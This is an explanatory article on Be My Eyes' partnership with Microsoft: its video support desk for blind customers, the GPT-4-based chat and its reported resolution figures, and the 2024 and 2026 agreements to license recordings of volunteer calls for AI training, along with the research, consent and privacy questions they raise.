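# Be My Eyes and Microsoft: AI customer support and training data from blind users

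## How Be My Eyes came to handle Microsoft's support for blind customers

Be My Eyes is a free smartphone app for people who are blind or have low vision. Users can video call a sighted volunteer, who describes what the phone's camera shows, or the support staff of a company that pays to be in the app. Since 2023 they can also send a photo to Be My AI, a feature built on OpenAI's GPT-4 vision model that describes the picture and answers questions about it. Microsoft takes support calls from blind customers through the app, and in 2024 it agreed with the company behind the app to use recorded volunteer calls to train its own AI models. Microsoft's *Disability data* (2024) presented that agreement as the next stage of the support work, which had by then been running for more than six years.

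### Who uses the app and who pays for it

Hans Jørgen Wiberg, who is visually impaired, started the Danish company Be My Eyes in 2015. Mannion, in *This app lets volunteers lend their sight to blind people*, traced the idea to a blind friend of Wiberg's who was already video-calling family and friends for help with everyday jobs, such as reading labels while cooking. The app connects users with strangers instead. A user presses a button to call volunteers, and the first to answer sees the picture from the user's camera and talks the user through the task. Users can call as often as they like. Most of the jobs are small. In *How to build tech for good — and turn a profit* (2021), a writer for the technology site The Next Web who volunteers on the app described spotting a phone charger in a messy room and identifying an item in a grocery store.

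Volunteers have always far outnumbered the people they help. In 2018 Mannion counted about 87,000 users and 1.5 million volunteers. Be My Eyes' *Respect, Trust, and Scale* (2026) put the totals at one million users and more than ten million volunteers. Be My AI does not seem to have reduced calls to volunteers, which rose alongside millions of AI sessions, according to Be My Eyes' *How AI and Humans Are Transforming Accessibility*.

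Be My Eyes' volunteers are unpaid, but the company still has to pay for software and staff. Alexander Jensen, then its community director, told Mannion that the company struggled at first to find revenue because it wanted everyone to be able to use the app, whether or not they could pay. It solved this by charging businesses for a direct line from the app to their support staff. Microsoft was the first paying customer. The pasta maker Barilla, the broadcaster Sky's Irish arm and Google came later. Microsoft has described the price only in outline. Its *Disability Support Playbook*, a guide for other companies that want to set up a similar support desk, mentions a small one-time integration cost plus a service cost.

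### Microsoft's desk joins the app

The Disability Answer Desk is Microsoft's free technical support service for customers with disabilities. According to Microsoft's playbook, it had a handful of agents in 2012 and was called the Accessibility Answer Desk. Microsoft renamed it because most callers wanted help with their internet access. Before the desk opened, according to the playbook, Microsoft staff listened in as a blind customer called the regular support line. The agent followed the normal troubleshooting routine and asked the customer to uninstall JAWS, the screen reader that read the display aloud, without which the customer could not have used the computer.

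Training agents in assistive technology fixes that kind of mistake, but an agent on the phone still cannot see the customer's screen, and the customer cannot describe it. Christian Erfurt, then chief executive of Be My Eyes, told The Next Web that Microsoft had come to the company with this problem. He said that when a spoken readout of the screen did not help a blind customer find the fault, the customer had to go to a service centre. Be My Eyes had meanwhile noticed that its sighted volunteers were getting more and more questions about technology, which they might not be able to answer.

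Specialized Help, a new part of the app, dealt with both. It connects users by video to a company's support agent instead of a volunteer. Microsoft was the first company to join, in February 2018, and opened the service to customers in twelve countries and territories, including the United States, India and South Africa. Later that year it extended the service to 24 hours a day, seven days a week, in English only.

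Veronica With Four Eyes' *Be My Eyes x Microsoft* (2018) describes an early customer's call to the desk through the app. The low-vision blogger's desktop computer was behaving strangely, so the agent read out a screen of small text, and together they solved the problem quickly. Microsoft had earlier featured the blogger in a video series, so the account is a friendly one, but it fairly illustrates what the camera adds. The blogger was already good with computers and only needed someone to read the screen briefly.

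Microsoft has since given 2017 as the starting date, both in Microsoft (2023), an announcement for that year's Global Accessibility Awareness Day, and in its 2024 post, which says the app joined the Disability Answer Desk in 2017. The evidence from the time favours February 2018 for the public service. Microsoft said in its launch announcement that the feature was available that day, and in its notice about round-the-clock support it gave the month as February. Be My Eyes gives the year as 2018. Erfurt's recollection that the first customer came after three years of work on the app also fits, since the app dates from 2015. Talks or a private trial in 2017 would explain the discrepancy, though none of these accounts mentions either.

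Microsoft's playbook reports that the video calls took 40 percent less time on average than ordinary phone support. Be My Eyes (2025) later reported a 47 percent reduction for Microsoft, along with a 58 percent better chance of solving the problem on the first call and a 5 percent rise in customer satisfaction. These later figures may mix human calls with AI chats, because Be My Eyes lists them under its live video product but describes Microsoft's customers as connecting with "a virtual agent".

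### The AI goes in front of the agents

The AI reached Microsoft's Disability Answer Desk in three steps during 2023. On 4 April, Be My Eyes' *Microsoft* (2023) announced that Microsoft had joined the test of Be My AI, then also called Virtual Volunteer. On 18 May, Microsoft announced a pilot that would add the GPT-4 functions to the desk, and named Hilton, Procter & Gamble, Sony and the National Federation of the Blind, an American organisation of blind people, as other participants. The worldwide launch followed on 15 November. Be My Eyes (2023) called it the first use of image-accepting AI in customer service for people with disabilities.

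Be My Eyes uses the example of installing a new version of Windows. The customer opens Specialized Help, finds Microsoft's profile and selects the option to chat with Be My AI. (Joe Lonergan, writing for the charity Vision Ireland, noted that the same part of the app already led to a human agent at Microsoft.) The AI greets the customer in Microsoft's name and asks how it can help. The customer writes a question and sends a photo, perhaps of the message on the computer's screen. Be My AI can then say whether the computer meets the requirements for the new version, explain each installation step, and suggest settings to suit the hardware. After each step, the customer can photograph the next screen and ask again.

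All the answers come as text. Customers can hear them through a phone's screen reader or read them on a refreshable braille display, a device with small pins that rise and fall to form braille characters. Deafblind people, who cannot use a voice call, can therefore use the service.

If the chat does not solve the problem, the customer can go on to a live agent. According to Be My Eyes' *Customer Accessibility Suite Spotlight* (2026), the agent in the current version receives the chat history, so the customer does not have to start again. The call has two-way audio and one-way video from the customer's rear phone camera. The agent can turn on the phone's light or take a screenshot. The agent can also ask the customer to move the camera, whereas the AI has to work with whatever the customer's photo shows.

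### What "90 percent resolved" means

At the launch, Be My Eyes reported that Be My AI had resolved more than 90 percent of the requests from Microsoft customers who tried it. It took four minutes on average, compared with twelve for calls that a live Microsoft agent answered through the app. Customer ratings averaged 4.85 out of 5. Press reports repeated the numbers, sometimes less precisely. *Be My Eyes AI offers GPT-4-powered support for blind Microsoft customers*, published on AIPressRoom, says the AI took "less than half" the time of a human agent, though by the company's own averages it took a third.

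Be My Eyes did not say how many customers or requests these averages covered, or give dates. It attributed the results to "initial beta testing". Microsoft joined the beta only in April, so the results cover at most seven months and possibly much less.

The bigger problem is the definition of "resolved". Be My Eyes explained the 90 percent by saying that only 10 percent of the customers who used the AI chose to go on to a human agent. As far as outsiders can tell, then, a request counted as resolved if the customer did not ask for a person. That would include customers who got their answer, but also those who gave up, asked a sighted relative, called one of the app's own volunteers, or phoned the desk the next morning. It would also include anyone who followed a wrong instruction and discovered the mistake only later. The 90 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share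 of problems the AI solved than as an estimate of it.

The AI may give customers wrong answers. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), which drew on interviews with 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI and on descriptions the AI had produced, found that it sometimes invented details and often failed to grasp what the user was trying to do. The study concerned Be My AI in general, and the version for Microsoft's customers may well do better on Microsoft's products. Still, customers who cannot see the screen have few ways of noticing that the AI has misread an error message, and if they don't notice, they have no reason to ask for an agent.

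The launch announcement left out an earlier figure for human agents. Six months before, Microsoft had reported that they resolved the issue in 95 percent of calls to the desk through Be My Eyes. If "resolved" meant the same thing in both cases, which neither company has shown, the AI was solving a slightly smaller share of problems than the human agents were.

It was probably solving them faster, though, and rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose every customer spends four minutes with the AI and one in ten then spends another twelve with an agent. The average is 5.2 minutes, still less than half of twelve. But this calculation doesn't account for which customers chose the AI and which chose an agent. Customers with simple questions may have tried the AI while those with harder problems went straight to a person. Chats that customers abandon after a minute also lower the average.

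The rating is the least informative of the three. The new average of 4.85 is higher than the 4.5 out of 5 Microsoft had reported for the human calls, but Be My Eyes did not make clear whether it covered the AI chats alone or the whole service, or how many customers gave a rating. Customers who left a chat in frustration may not have rated it.

The AI may still have worked well. A four-minute chat may suit a customer who wants a line of text read at two in the morning. But Be My Eyes sells the same product to other companies, and it used the launch announcement to invite them to get in touch. Asking customers a week later whether their problem had stayed fixed would have taken little effort and resolved most of these doubts.

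Little independent opinion of the service is available. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, praised it in the launch announcement and said that customer service had long been "a significant source of frustration for blind consumers", but the federation had taken part in the pilot. Shaun Preece recorded an independent podcast demonstration, Double Tap's *Using Microsoft’s Disability Answer Desk Via Be My AI (Demo)*, but a single demonstration can't show how often the chat works. Detailed complaints about the Microsoft chat are also hard to find, but this is weak evidence that it works well because nobody has published how many people use it.

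### The service in 2026

Customers can still reach Microsoft through Be My Eyes. Specialized Help has become the Service Directory, where users look up a company, and Service Connect, which covers the live calls and the AI chat that comes before them if the company has enabled it. Be My Eyes has also sold the chat as Service AI.

The human service has shorter hours than in 2018, when it ran 24 hours a day, seven days a week. In June 2026, Microsoft's support page offered the video calls from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. Pacific time on weekdays and from 6 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekends, a total of 102 hours a week.

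The AI chat probably still runs for Microsoft's customers in some form, but this is less certain. The support page lists Be My Eyes only as a live video call and separately promotes Microsoft's own AI tool, Ask Microsoft Accessibility. However, Jenny Lay-Flurrie, Microsoft's chief accessibility officer, wrote in *A Decade of Building for Everyone* in January 2026 that AI now resolves 60 percent of issues at the Disability Answer Desk, though she didn't name the AI. Be My Eyes was still using Microsoft as a case study in August 2026.

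Lay-Flurrie's 60 percent need not contradict the 90 percent figure from 2023. The older figure counted only customers who tried the AI, while the newer one appears to cover everyone who contacts the desk, including deaf customers who call in sign language. If two thirds of all issues began with an AI and nine tenths of those ended there, the result would be 60 percent. However, the shorter hours make the old measure less reliable, because a customer who is stuck at midnight has no agent to ask for, and the chat would count as a success simply because it wasn't transferred.

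## The 2024 agreement to share videos, and the case for it

Be My Eyes keeps recordings of users' calls to volunteers, mainly to check quality and safety. On 26 July, the anniversary of the Americans with Disabilities Act, Be My Eyes (2024) announced that it would also supply these videos to organisations that train AI models, but did not name any. On 17 October, Be My Eyes (2024) named Microsoft as the first recipient.

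Before the new plan, Be My Eyes' terms already allowed it to share photos and videos for research and AI training, although it said it did not normally share anything with third parties. In July it gave up that permission for photos, kept it for videos, and let users opt out.

### What Microsoft receives

The agreement covers volunteer calls, which Be My Eyes says users most often make to tell products apart, have instructions read out, or have images described. A typical recording might show two tins on a kitchen counter while a volunteer says which one contains tomatoes.

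Be My Eyes left out photos sent to Be My AI and the answers to them, except when users sign a separate agreement to test new models. It also left out calls through its workplace product, calls to friends and family through its Groups feature, and all calls to companies' support staff through Specialized Help.

That last exclusion covers Microsoft's own support calls, because the Disability Answer Desk takes its video calls through Specialized Help. A recording of a blind customer showing a Microsoft agent a frozen laptop should therefore not end up in the training data. This follows from the rule, but neither company has said so about the desk specifically. Microsoft linked the agreement to its support work, but the videos come from a different part of the app and mostly concern other things.

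Be My Eyes said, without explaining why, that the photos were unlikely to be useful for training and might reinforce existing bias. One plausible reason is that each photo comes with a description written by OpenAI's model, so a new model trained on the pairs would learn the old one's mistakes. In a volunteer call, a sighted person gives the description. Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Partners With Microsoft To Help Train AI Models*, a summary of an interview with both companies, says the videos are valuable partly for these spoken exchanges and for images that are hard to find online. It also calls the videos "anonymized", but Be My Eyes promised only to remove personal details from the metadata, the information stored with each file. A face, a voice or an address on an envelope in the video can still identify someone.

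In their announcements, neither company gave the number of videos, the price or the models Microsoft would train. Microsoft said it wanted to make AI better at understanding and describing scenes, to benefit blind and low-vision people.

### The argument for sharing

Wiberg, the founder of Be My Eyes, said there was "a moral imperative" to make AI models account for blind people in a way that matched their actual experiences and abilities. The company compared AI with the early web, whose developers rushed ahead without thinking about accessibility. It said more than 90 percent of websites still contain elements that blind people can't use, and it expected the same neglect to do more harm in AI because AI is more useful to them.

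The comparison is a good argument for acting early but a weaker one for sharing videos. Websites mostly fail blind visitors because developers leave out things that screen readers need, such as text labels on buttons and pictures. Developers could have added these without collecting any data from blind people.

Bryan Bashin, vice chair of Be My Eyes, gave a more concrete example. He said feedback and data from the 19,000 blind people who tested Be My AI in 2023 persuaded OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions of faces in photos. This is good evidence that blind users can change a major AI product, though by Bashin's account the change was to a restriction on what the model could tell them. They had also joined a test and could argue with the developer about the results, which someone whose old volunteer call goes into a training set cannot do.

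Microsoft's Jenny Lay-Flurrie argued that the datasets used to train AI reflect a world that "isn't designed for disabled people". Both companies call the problem a "disability data desert", meaning that disabled people's objects, images and experiences are missing from the data or mislabelled. According to Double Tap, Lay-Flurrie expected the videos to improve Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for describing the world to blind people, and "Azure Copilot". Azure Copilot is an assistant for people who manage cloud services, so Double Tap's summary may mean Microsoft's Copilot assistants more generally.

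Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, also endorsed Be My Eyes' principles for data sharing in the July announcement, three months before the company named a recipient. He said that no model could replace "the truth of our lived experience" and urged other companies to follow the example. His endorsement matters because the federation represents blind people and has no obvious reason to want Microsoft to have their data.

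### Where the 30 percent comes from

To support its case, Microsoft said that disability objects, such as braille devices, appear less often in popular training datasets, and that AI recognises them about 30 percent less accurately as a result. It credited the finding to a recent Microsoft Research paper without naming it. The description fits *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023).

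CLIP is an OpenAI model that many other image systems have used as a component. It measures how well a piece of text fits a picture, and it identifies an object by picking the best fit from a set of possible labels. Massiceti and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP on two collections of blind people's images. The first, ORBIT, has videos of 486 objects that 67 blind and low-vision people filmed with their phones. The second, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 photos from users of a visual assistance app. On average, CLIP was 15 percentage points less accurate on these images than on two standard collections of pictures from the web. The gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points, depending on the version.

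The test on disability objects, meaning objects that assist blind people, used only the ORBIT dataset and gave CLIP 20 possible labels for each picture. When an object appeared alone, CLIP identified it correctly in 58.9 percent of pictures of everyday objects, such as keys, but in only 41.8 percent of pictures of disability objects. In cluttered scenes, the scores fell to 50.9 and 25.8 percent.

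Microsoft's "30 percent" could come from either of two calculations. The first score for disability objects is 29 percent lower than the one for everyday objects. A statistical analysis in the paper also put objects that only blind people use 29 percentage points behind. The paper's text gives a gap of 21.1 points where its table implies 17.1. The gap is large by any of these calculations.

Massiceti and colleagues also searched the captions of three large training datasets and found that disability objects appeared 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones. Versions of CLIP trained on more data did better on both kinds of object, but the gap between them stayed about the same. This suggests that collecting more web data won't close the gap. These findings don't prove Microsoft's causal claim, because nobody trained a version with more disability objects to see whether the gap shrank.

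Poor lighting also reduced CLIP's accuracy, by 23 points in ORBIT and 8 in VizWiz. Blur reduced it by 11 points in ORBIT and 1 in VizWiz. CLIP was 7 points less accurate when labels described objects by material, as blind people often do, than when they described them by colour.

When the researchers gave CLIP just five example pictures of each object, its accuracy on disability objects that appeared alone rose from 41.8 to 86.2 percent, only 2.1 points behind everyday objects. In cluttered scenes it rose to 54.5 percent, still 14.6 points behind, and even 40 examples did not close that gap. The method also needed a version of CLIP already trained on a very large dataset. Their other suggestions included collecting pictures from the websites of assistive device makers and having apps warn users about bad lighting.

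A developer who only wants a model to recognise a braille notetaker probably doesn't need thousands of volunteer calls, because a few good pictures help a lot. The calls could be more useful for cluttered scenes, where a few pictures were not enough.

The paper Microsoft cited dates from November 2023, eleven months before the agreement, and tested CLIP, which was older still. Be My AI already ran on GPT-4's vision model, a much more capable system that Massiceti and colleagues did not test. The 30 percent figure therefore shows that the disability data gap was real in an earlier generation of models, but it is weak evidence of how large the gap is now.

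### How newer models do

Newer models still have trouble with blind people's videos. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 530 videos from visually impaired people who post on sites such as YouTube and Bilibili, plus 231 staged ones. It tests models on three tasks: warning a walker about obstacles without being asked, answering questions, and guiding someone step by step to a goal, such as finding an object. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best overall score, 28.8 out of 100. It scored 62.9 on questions and 51.7 on guidance, but only 21.9 on warnings, which count for most of the overall score.

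Liu and colleagues blamed the guidance results partly on blurred or oddly angled footage. Training on more footage like this might help. The researchers also found that models gave answers that didn't fit a blind user's needs. When asked to help find an object, a model might respond "pick it up" without giving the object's location.

These scores don't measure the disability data gap directly. Massiceti and colleagues compared blind people's pictures with other pictures, but Liu and colleagues had no matching videos by sighted people. Warning a walker at the right moment may be hard for current AI, whoever holds the camera. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

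*PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of the footage from the effect of the answers. It used EgoBlind, a collection of first-person videos by blind people with questions that blind users had checked. Each question came with reference answers, which an AI grader uses to mark a system's reply. Li and colleagues had AI systems score these answers and rewrite the weak ones to suit a blind listener, with clear directions, safety information and no padding. Four people then checked the results against the videos. Li and colleagues trained three small open models on the same questions, once with the original answers and once with the revised set. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly.

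| Model | No extra training | Blind users' videos, original answers | Same videos, rewritten answers | Rewritten answers plus further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 54.4 | 55.6 | 62.9 | 67.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 51.0 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Training on blind people's videos with the original answers added only one or two points. Rewriting the answers added another three to seven. The further tuning gave the models different instructions for different kinds of question and rewarded correctness first and helpfulness second.

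The comparison favors the rewritten answers because the test used answers rewritten in the same way, which gave a model trained on that style an advantage with the grader. The models were also small and trained on only 2,389 questions, so a company with far more video might gain more from the footage itself. Still, the result suggests that adding blind people's videos to a training set may not be enough. Volunteers are not trained describers, and some will answer vaguely or at length. Microsoft would need to pick out the exchanges that helped the caller.

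### Missing data or unhelpful answers?

Be My AI offers a practical check, since it is already in daily use. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand blind users* (Mirchandani, October 2026) reported that a University of Maryland study found that Be My AI often gave long answers when users needed something specific. The findings match those of *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, February 2026). That study observed 11 blind people using Be My AI in a laboratory and then had them use it at home for ten days, which produced 418 exchanges in all.

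In 286 of the 363 exchanges from daily life, users got what they needed within a few turns, but they had to listen to a lot of text. The median exchange at home had 10 words from the user and 160 from the AI. Much of this was because the app did not let users ask a question with their first photo. Someone looking for their keys had to send a picture, listen to a description of the whole room, and only then ask about the keys. Six of the 11 participants considered this a serious limitation.

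Some fixes needed no new training. When one participant told the AI that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame, it began to describe where things were relative to each other rather than to the edges of the photo. The model could already do this but did not by default. Participants also wanted shorter answers when they were in a hurry and an app that remembered their preferences, and Be My Eyes could build both without anyone's videos.

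Other failures look more like gaps in what the model can do. It told one user that a bag of salad had an expiry date of February 2024, which the user knew was too old to be right. It avoided estimating distances. Most often, the text the user wanted was outside the photo or unreadable, and the AI offered general advice such as holding the camera steady. One participant photographed a bottle from many angles and asked the AI how to improve the picture, but never got a clear one. Taking more photos solved about two thirds of these problems.

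The volunteer calls could help most with this. Volunteers constantly tell callers to tilt the phone, move back or turn the packet over, and the video shows whether the instruction worked. Ordinary web pictures don't include such instructions and their results, and neither do Be My AI's photos and written answers. These recorded instructions are a better argument for the agreement than the braille devices in Microsoft's announcement, because the failures that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues describe mostly involved bottles, packets and appliance controls, which sighted people own too.

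Companies' own rules also cause some of the trouble. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study of blind and low-vision people using a similar app, participants asked follow-up questions in 68 percent of 551 entries. Privacy filters, other built-in restrictions and poor photos often cut the conversation short. More training data won't remove a filter that a company has chosen to keep, as Bashin's example of the faces shows. It also won't necessarily make a model flag uncertain answers. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reported research in which AI tools often gave blind users guesses without any sign that they were guesses.

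### What came of the videos, and the agreement with Meta

More than two years after the announcement, Microsoft does not seem to have published any model, dataset or evaluation that used the videos. It may well have used them, since AI companies rarely list everything that goes into a model, but outsiders can't tell whether the videos improved Seeing AI or anything else. Microsoft could find out fairly easily by testing a model on ORBIT before and after training it on the videos. Publishing the result would give users some idea of what their recordings had achieved.

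On 27 February, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that it would also supply "multimodal video data" to Meta, the owner of Facebook, again without Be My AI's photos or answers. It said the recordings represented the experience of both blind users and "the volunteers who support them". The announcement repeated Wiberg's 2024 statement about a moral imperative but included no new endorsement from the National Federation of the Blind.

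Meta sells glasses with a camera and an AI assistant, which many blind people use, and the videos should make them more accessible. Be My Eyes said the data would also improve Meta's models on "a number of general tasks", which it did not specify. Video of ordinary homes, filmed by a person doing a task while someone else talks them through it, could be useful to almost any company training AI to interpret the physical world.

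The original case for sharing videos was that AI developers were leaving blind people out. That does not clearly justify using the videos to improve Meta's products for everyone else, though blind people may also benefit from better general models. Be My Eyes says the agreement bars Meta from using the videos for marketing or profiling, but mentions no limit on how Meta can use a model trained on them.

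## Consent, privacy and the response of users

On 25 July 2024, Be My Eyes emailed users about its plan to share videos of volunteer calls, a day before announcing it. In *An Important Message for All Users of the Be My Eyes App*, Wiberg (2024) explained the reasons and gave users a personal link for opting out, which he said he hoped they would not click. Be My Eyes treated users who did not opt out as having agreed.

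### The promises of 2024 and the policy of 2026

The email and the public announcement listed nearly the same safeguards. In the announcement, Be My Eyes also promised to name the organisations that received videos. The table compares these promises with Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on 1 September.

| Subject | Promise of July 2024 | Policy of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
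| Opting out | Covers past, present and future videos, with no loss of service | Still available with no loss of service, but cannot reach videos already shared |
| Photos sent to Be My AI | No sharing for training, except in tests where users sign a separate agreement | No training by Be My Eyes or its AI providers |
| Deletion | A time limit for "all image data" by January 2025 | Be My Eyes deletes Be My AI queries after 60 days but keeps call recordings indefinitely, unless the caller asks it to delete them |
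| Limits on recipients | No marketing, no passing videos to unaffiliated organisations, safe storage, deletion after training | Similar limits, plus a duty of confidentiality |
| Names of recipients | Be My Eyes will disclose them | Be My Eyes will disclose new ones at least once a year |
| Blind board members | Final authority over AI training and data decisions, including a veto | No mention |

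Most of the promises remain. The privacy policy doesn't mention the board members' veto, so users can't tell from it whether the veto still exists or whether anyone has used it. The board members may still have it, since companies don't usually include their internal rules in their privacy policies.

Under the policy, an organisation that receives videos becomes their data controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the personal data in them. Microsoft is therefore responsible for its own copies, within the limits of its contract.

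The company's permission to share videos dates back to at least September 2023, when Be My Eyes (2023) included it in a summary of new terms. Several years earlier, when the app had about 120,000 users, the company told Cool Blind Tech that it used the content of calls only to remove inappropriate material.

In February 2025, slightly late, Be My Eyes (2025) announced that it would delete photos within 30 days. By September 2026 the limit was 60 days. This change probably came in a version of the policy before September's, because the changes listed for September concern data from Europe.

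### Consent by default

Microsoft called transparency and user control the guiding principles of the agreement. That description has some merit, because Be My Eyes emailed users individually, and they could opt out with one click and lost nothing by doing so. The email came twelve weeks before the announcement that Microsoft would receive videos. Since February 2025, users have also had a switch in the app's settings.

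The email's subject line mentioned neither AI nor videos, and the opt-out link came after about a dozen paragraphs. Users who missed the email or stopped reading early stayed in without having decided to. An opt-in would have separated them from the users who agreed. It would also have produced fewer videos, perhaps from a less varied group, which matters if the aim is to represent blind users in general.

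Many blind people might well have agreed if asked. In *AccessShare* (2024), a study of how blind people decide whether to share data they have collected, most participants (seven) chose to share theirs. A common reason was that they saw nothing worrying in the data. Asking for written consent by email afterwards worked poorly, and participants preferred to consent verbally during a session with the researchers. However, they were deciding about data from one study, which is easier to think through than years of phone calls.

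Consent is harder to defend for sensitive information, such as health details. Be My Eyes takes part in the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, under which American companies can receive personal data from Europe. The framework normally requires opt-in consent before a company passes sensitive information to a third party, with an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public". Be My Eyes relies on this exception, arguing that users who deliberately show or mention something sensitive in a call have made it public themselves. It adds that it shares videos only after giving users the chance to opt out.

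This argument is weak. A call to one volunteer is not public in any ordinary sense, and Be My Eyes doesn't treat it as public when volunteers misuse it. In April 2026, Be My Eyes condemned volunteers who had posted calls on social media, called the posts dehumanizing and said it would ban those responsible where it could identify them. It put the number at fewer than 30 in 1.5 million calls. The argument also covers only what a user "deliberately directs" into a call, and someone who asks about a tin of soup may not know that the camera also shows a prescription.

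Be My Eyes similarly argues that users make their blindness or low vision public by choosing a service designed for blind people. It also says it does not use this status to select videos for licensing. It has little need to, because only blind and low-vision users may call volunteers, and AI companies want the videos because they come from these users.

The US Federal Trade Commission enforces the framework, and European users can also complain to their national data protection authority. Either body could take a stricter view than the company does.

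### A letter read aloud

A caller might hold up a hospital letter that gives their name, home address and appointment date, and ask a volunteer to read it.

Before sharing the recording, Be My Eyes removes the caller's account details from the file. The name and address are still visible on the page and audible when the volunteer reads them out. Be My Eyes also uses automated tools to look for videos with sensitive personal information and exclude them. But if the page is blurred and the tools miss the spoken details, Microsoft receives a video of an identifiable person's hospital letter. Be My Eyes does not say in the policy how the tools work or how often they fail.

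The company says it can't guarantee that it will remove "all, or even most" of the personal information in a video, and it gives spoken names, mail and prescriptions as examples of what it might share.

Be My Eyes says callers should keep such things out of volunteer calls. It advises them not to show mail with their address on it, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid sharing private or health information with volunteers. But a blind person may need help to find out what a letter is, and by then the camera has recorded it. Although the participants in *AccessShare* tried to keep personal information and bystanders out of their photos, the researchers still found personal information in some of them.

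For sensitive calls, Be My Eyes recommends calling friends or family through Groups rather than a volunteer. This works if a friend or relative is free and the caller doesn't mind them seeing the private information. A photo sent to Be My AI would also stay out of training, although the terms ban private information there too. A user who only wants to keep a letter away from AI developers is therefore better off showing it to Be My AI than to a volunteer.

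### Taking a video back

A caller can ask Be My Eyes to delete a recording, and the company promises to do so within 30 days. The request doesn't cover any copy Microsoft already has. Be My Eyes says it cannot identify or delete shared videos on other systems.

Removing the metadata may be part of the reason, since the recipient can no longer tell whose video it has. Be My Eyes could get around this fairly simply by giving each file a random code and keeping the list of matching callers to itself. It could then ask the recipient to delete a file by its code, without revealing the caller's name.

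Be My Eyes' other protection is that recipients must destroy videos after using them for research and development. The policy gives no deadline, and destroying a video doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

The policy also doesn't let users choose among recipients, so someone can't share videos with Microsoft but not Meta. And because Be My Eyes promises to name new recipients only once a year, a user could learn about one after it already had the videos. In practice, the company has publicly announced both Microsoft and Meta, but six months after the Meta announcement, the current policy still gives only Microsoft as an example of a company that has received videos.

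All this matters more because Be My Eyes stores calls indefinitely. In 2024 it promised a time limit for "all image data", which could easily have included videos. It evidently meant only photos, since it presented the 30-day limit on photos and AI descriptions as keeping the promise. Quality checks, safety and police requests are good reasons to keep calls for a while, but they don't obviously justify keeping an ordinary call about a tin of tomatoes for ten years. Old recordings remain available for future agreements, and users' information could be among the assets transferred if the company is sold or goes bankrupt.

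The legal documents also protect users less than the list of safeguards suggests. The limits on sharing are in the privacy policy, which Be My Eyes says is not a contract. In the terms of service, which are a contract, users grant the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use and commercialise their recordings, including their name, voice and likeness, and waive their privacy rights in those recordings. Be My Eyes' *Terms & Conditions* (2023) contained the same licence. Opting out limits how the company uses the licence but doesn't cancel it. Regulators can act against companies that break their published privacy promises, so the policy gives users some protection, but they would be safer if the contract contained the same limits.

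### Payment

In its 2023 summary, Be My Eyes said that it did not sell the limited personal information it collected. Under its current policy, however, third parties may pay for videos, and sharing them "may be considered a sale of personal data" if they contain personal information. Some US privacy laws define a sale broadly enough to include this. Be My Eyes says it does not otherwise sell personal data.

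Neither Wiberg's email nor the announcement the next day mentioned payment. Both presented the plan as a way to make AI fairer to blind people. It may do that, but a user deciding whether to take part would reasonably want to know that the company could earn money from it. Some would have agreed anyway, because the app is free and needs funding. Users receive nothing under the terms.

Christian Erfurt, the former chief executive of Be My Eyes, told Cool Blind Tech that he never wanted to resort to advertising based on user data. The company has kept to this in its sharing agreements, which forbid using the data for advertising or marketing. In October 2024, Be My Eyes said Microsoft could use the videos only for training.

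### The volunteers' voices

The caller's camera doesn't show the volunteer, but the recording includes the volunteer's voice. Under the terms of service, volunteers consent to the recording of calls they answer, give the caller any ownership rights they have in the video, and accept the licence that the caller grants to Be My Eyes. The ownership clause was already in the 2023 terms, so volunteers who read it had some notice before the AI plan.

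It is less clear whether anyone told the sighted volunteers about the plan itself. Robophilosophy's *Video Data For the Training of AI Models*, a short note on Wiberg's email, reported that the email went to all users. But the email distinguishes "users" from "sighted volunteers" and addresses its arguments to blind readers. Some volunteers may still have received it or a version of it.

Volunteers' choices are also unclear. When Be My Eyes announced its agreement with Meta, it said that anyone using its services could opt out of having "their videos" used. But under the terms, a call belongs to the blind person who started it, so a volunteer has no videos to withdraw. Likewise, the policy offers to delete recordings for blind and low-vision users, and "other data" for everyone. Be My Eyes says it applies European privacy rights to volunteers as well as users. Those rights don't depend on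 who owns a recording, so a volunteer could try to use them to object. Otherwise, the only sure way for volunteers to stay out of future training data is to stop answering calls.

Relatives and visitors who appear in a video have even less say. Most will never have seen the terms, in which the caller promises that the recording doesn't violate anyone else's rights.

### What users said

The longest public discussion was about photos and began before the video plan. In May, blindpk (2024, *Be My Eyes and privacy*) asked on AppleVis, a site for blind users of Apple products, whether people could stop Be My AI from training on their pictures. The privacy policy at the time allowed the outside AI provider to train on them, but the company's FAQ said that no such training took place. Two weeks later, Be My Eyes replied that it was not training on the images but might do so in the future. It said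 users could not opt out of storage, though it could delete their whole account. Another user, Tara, had asked for one photo to be removed and lost every stored image, but kept the account.

The worried users mostly argued that blind people can't check what a camera has caught. Enes Deniz asked how anyone could know what was in a picture before getting the description. blindpk thought that companies serving blind people should therefore take more care than other companies, and pointed out that the information might belong to somebody else.

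Tara partly disagreed, saying that people usually know their own surroundings and can photograph a food packet away from any papers. Tara made exceptions for shared homes and public places, and still wanted users to choose whether their data was used for training. Tarja was not worried at all, saying that social media and smartphones probably already held more sensitive information.

Tara's advice is sensible for a single photo but works less well for a video call, because calls last longer and volunteers often ask the caller to move the camera around to find something. The thread is therefore more relevant to the video plan than its subject suggests, even though most of the posts predate the plan. One participant, Magic Retina, decided in June to keep calling volunteers but avoid Be My AI because of the stored images. Five weeks later, Be My Eyes excluded the photos from training and announced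 that it would share the volunteer calls.

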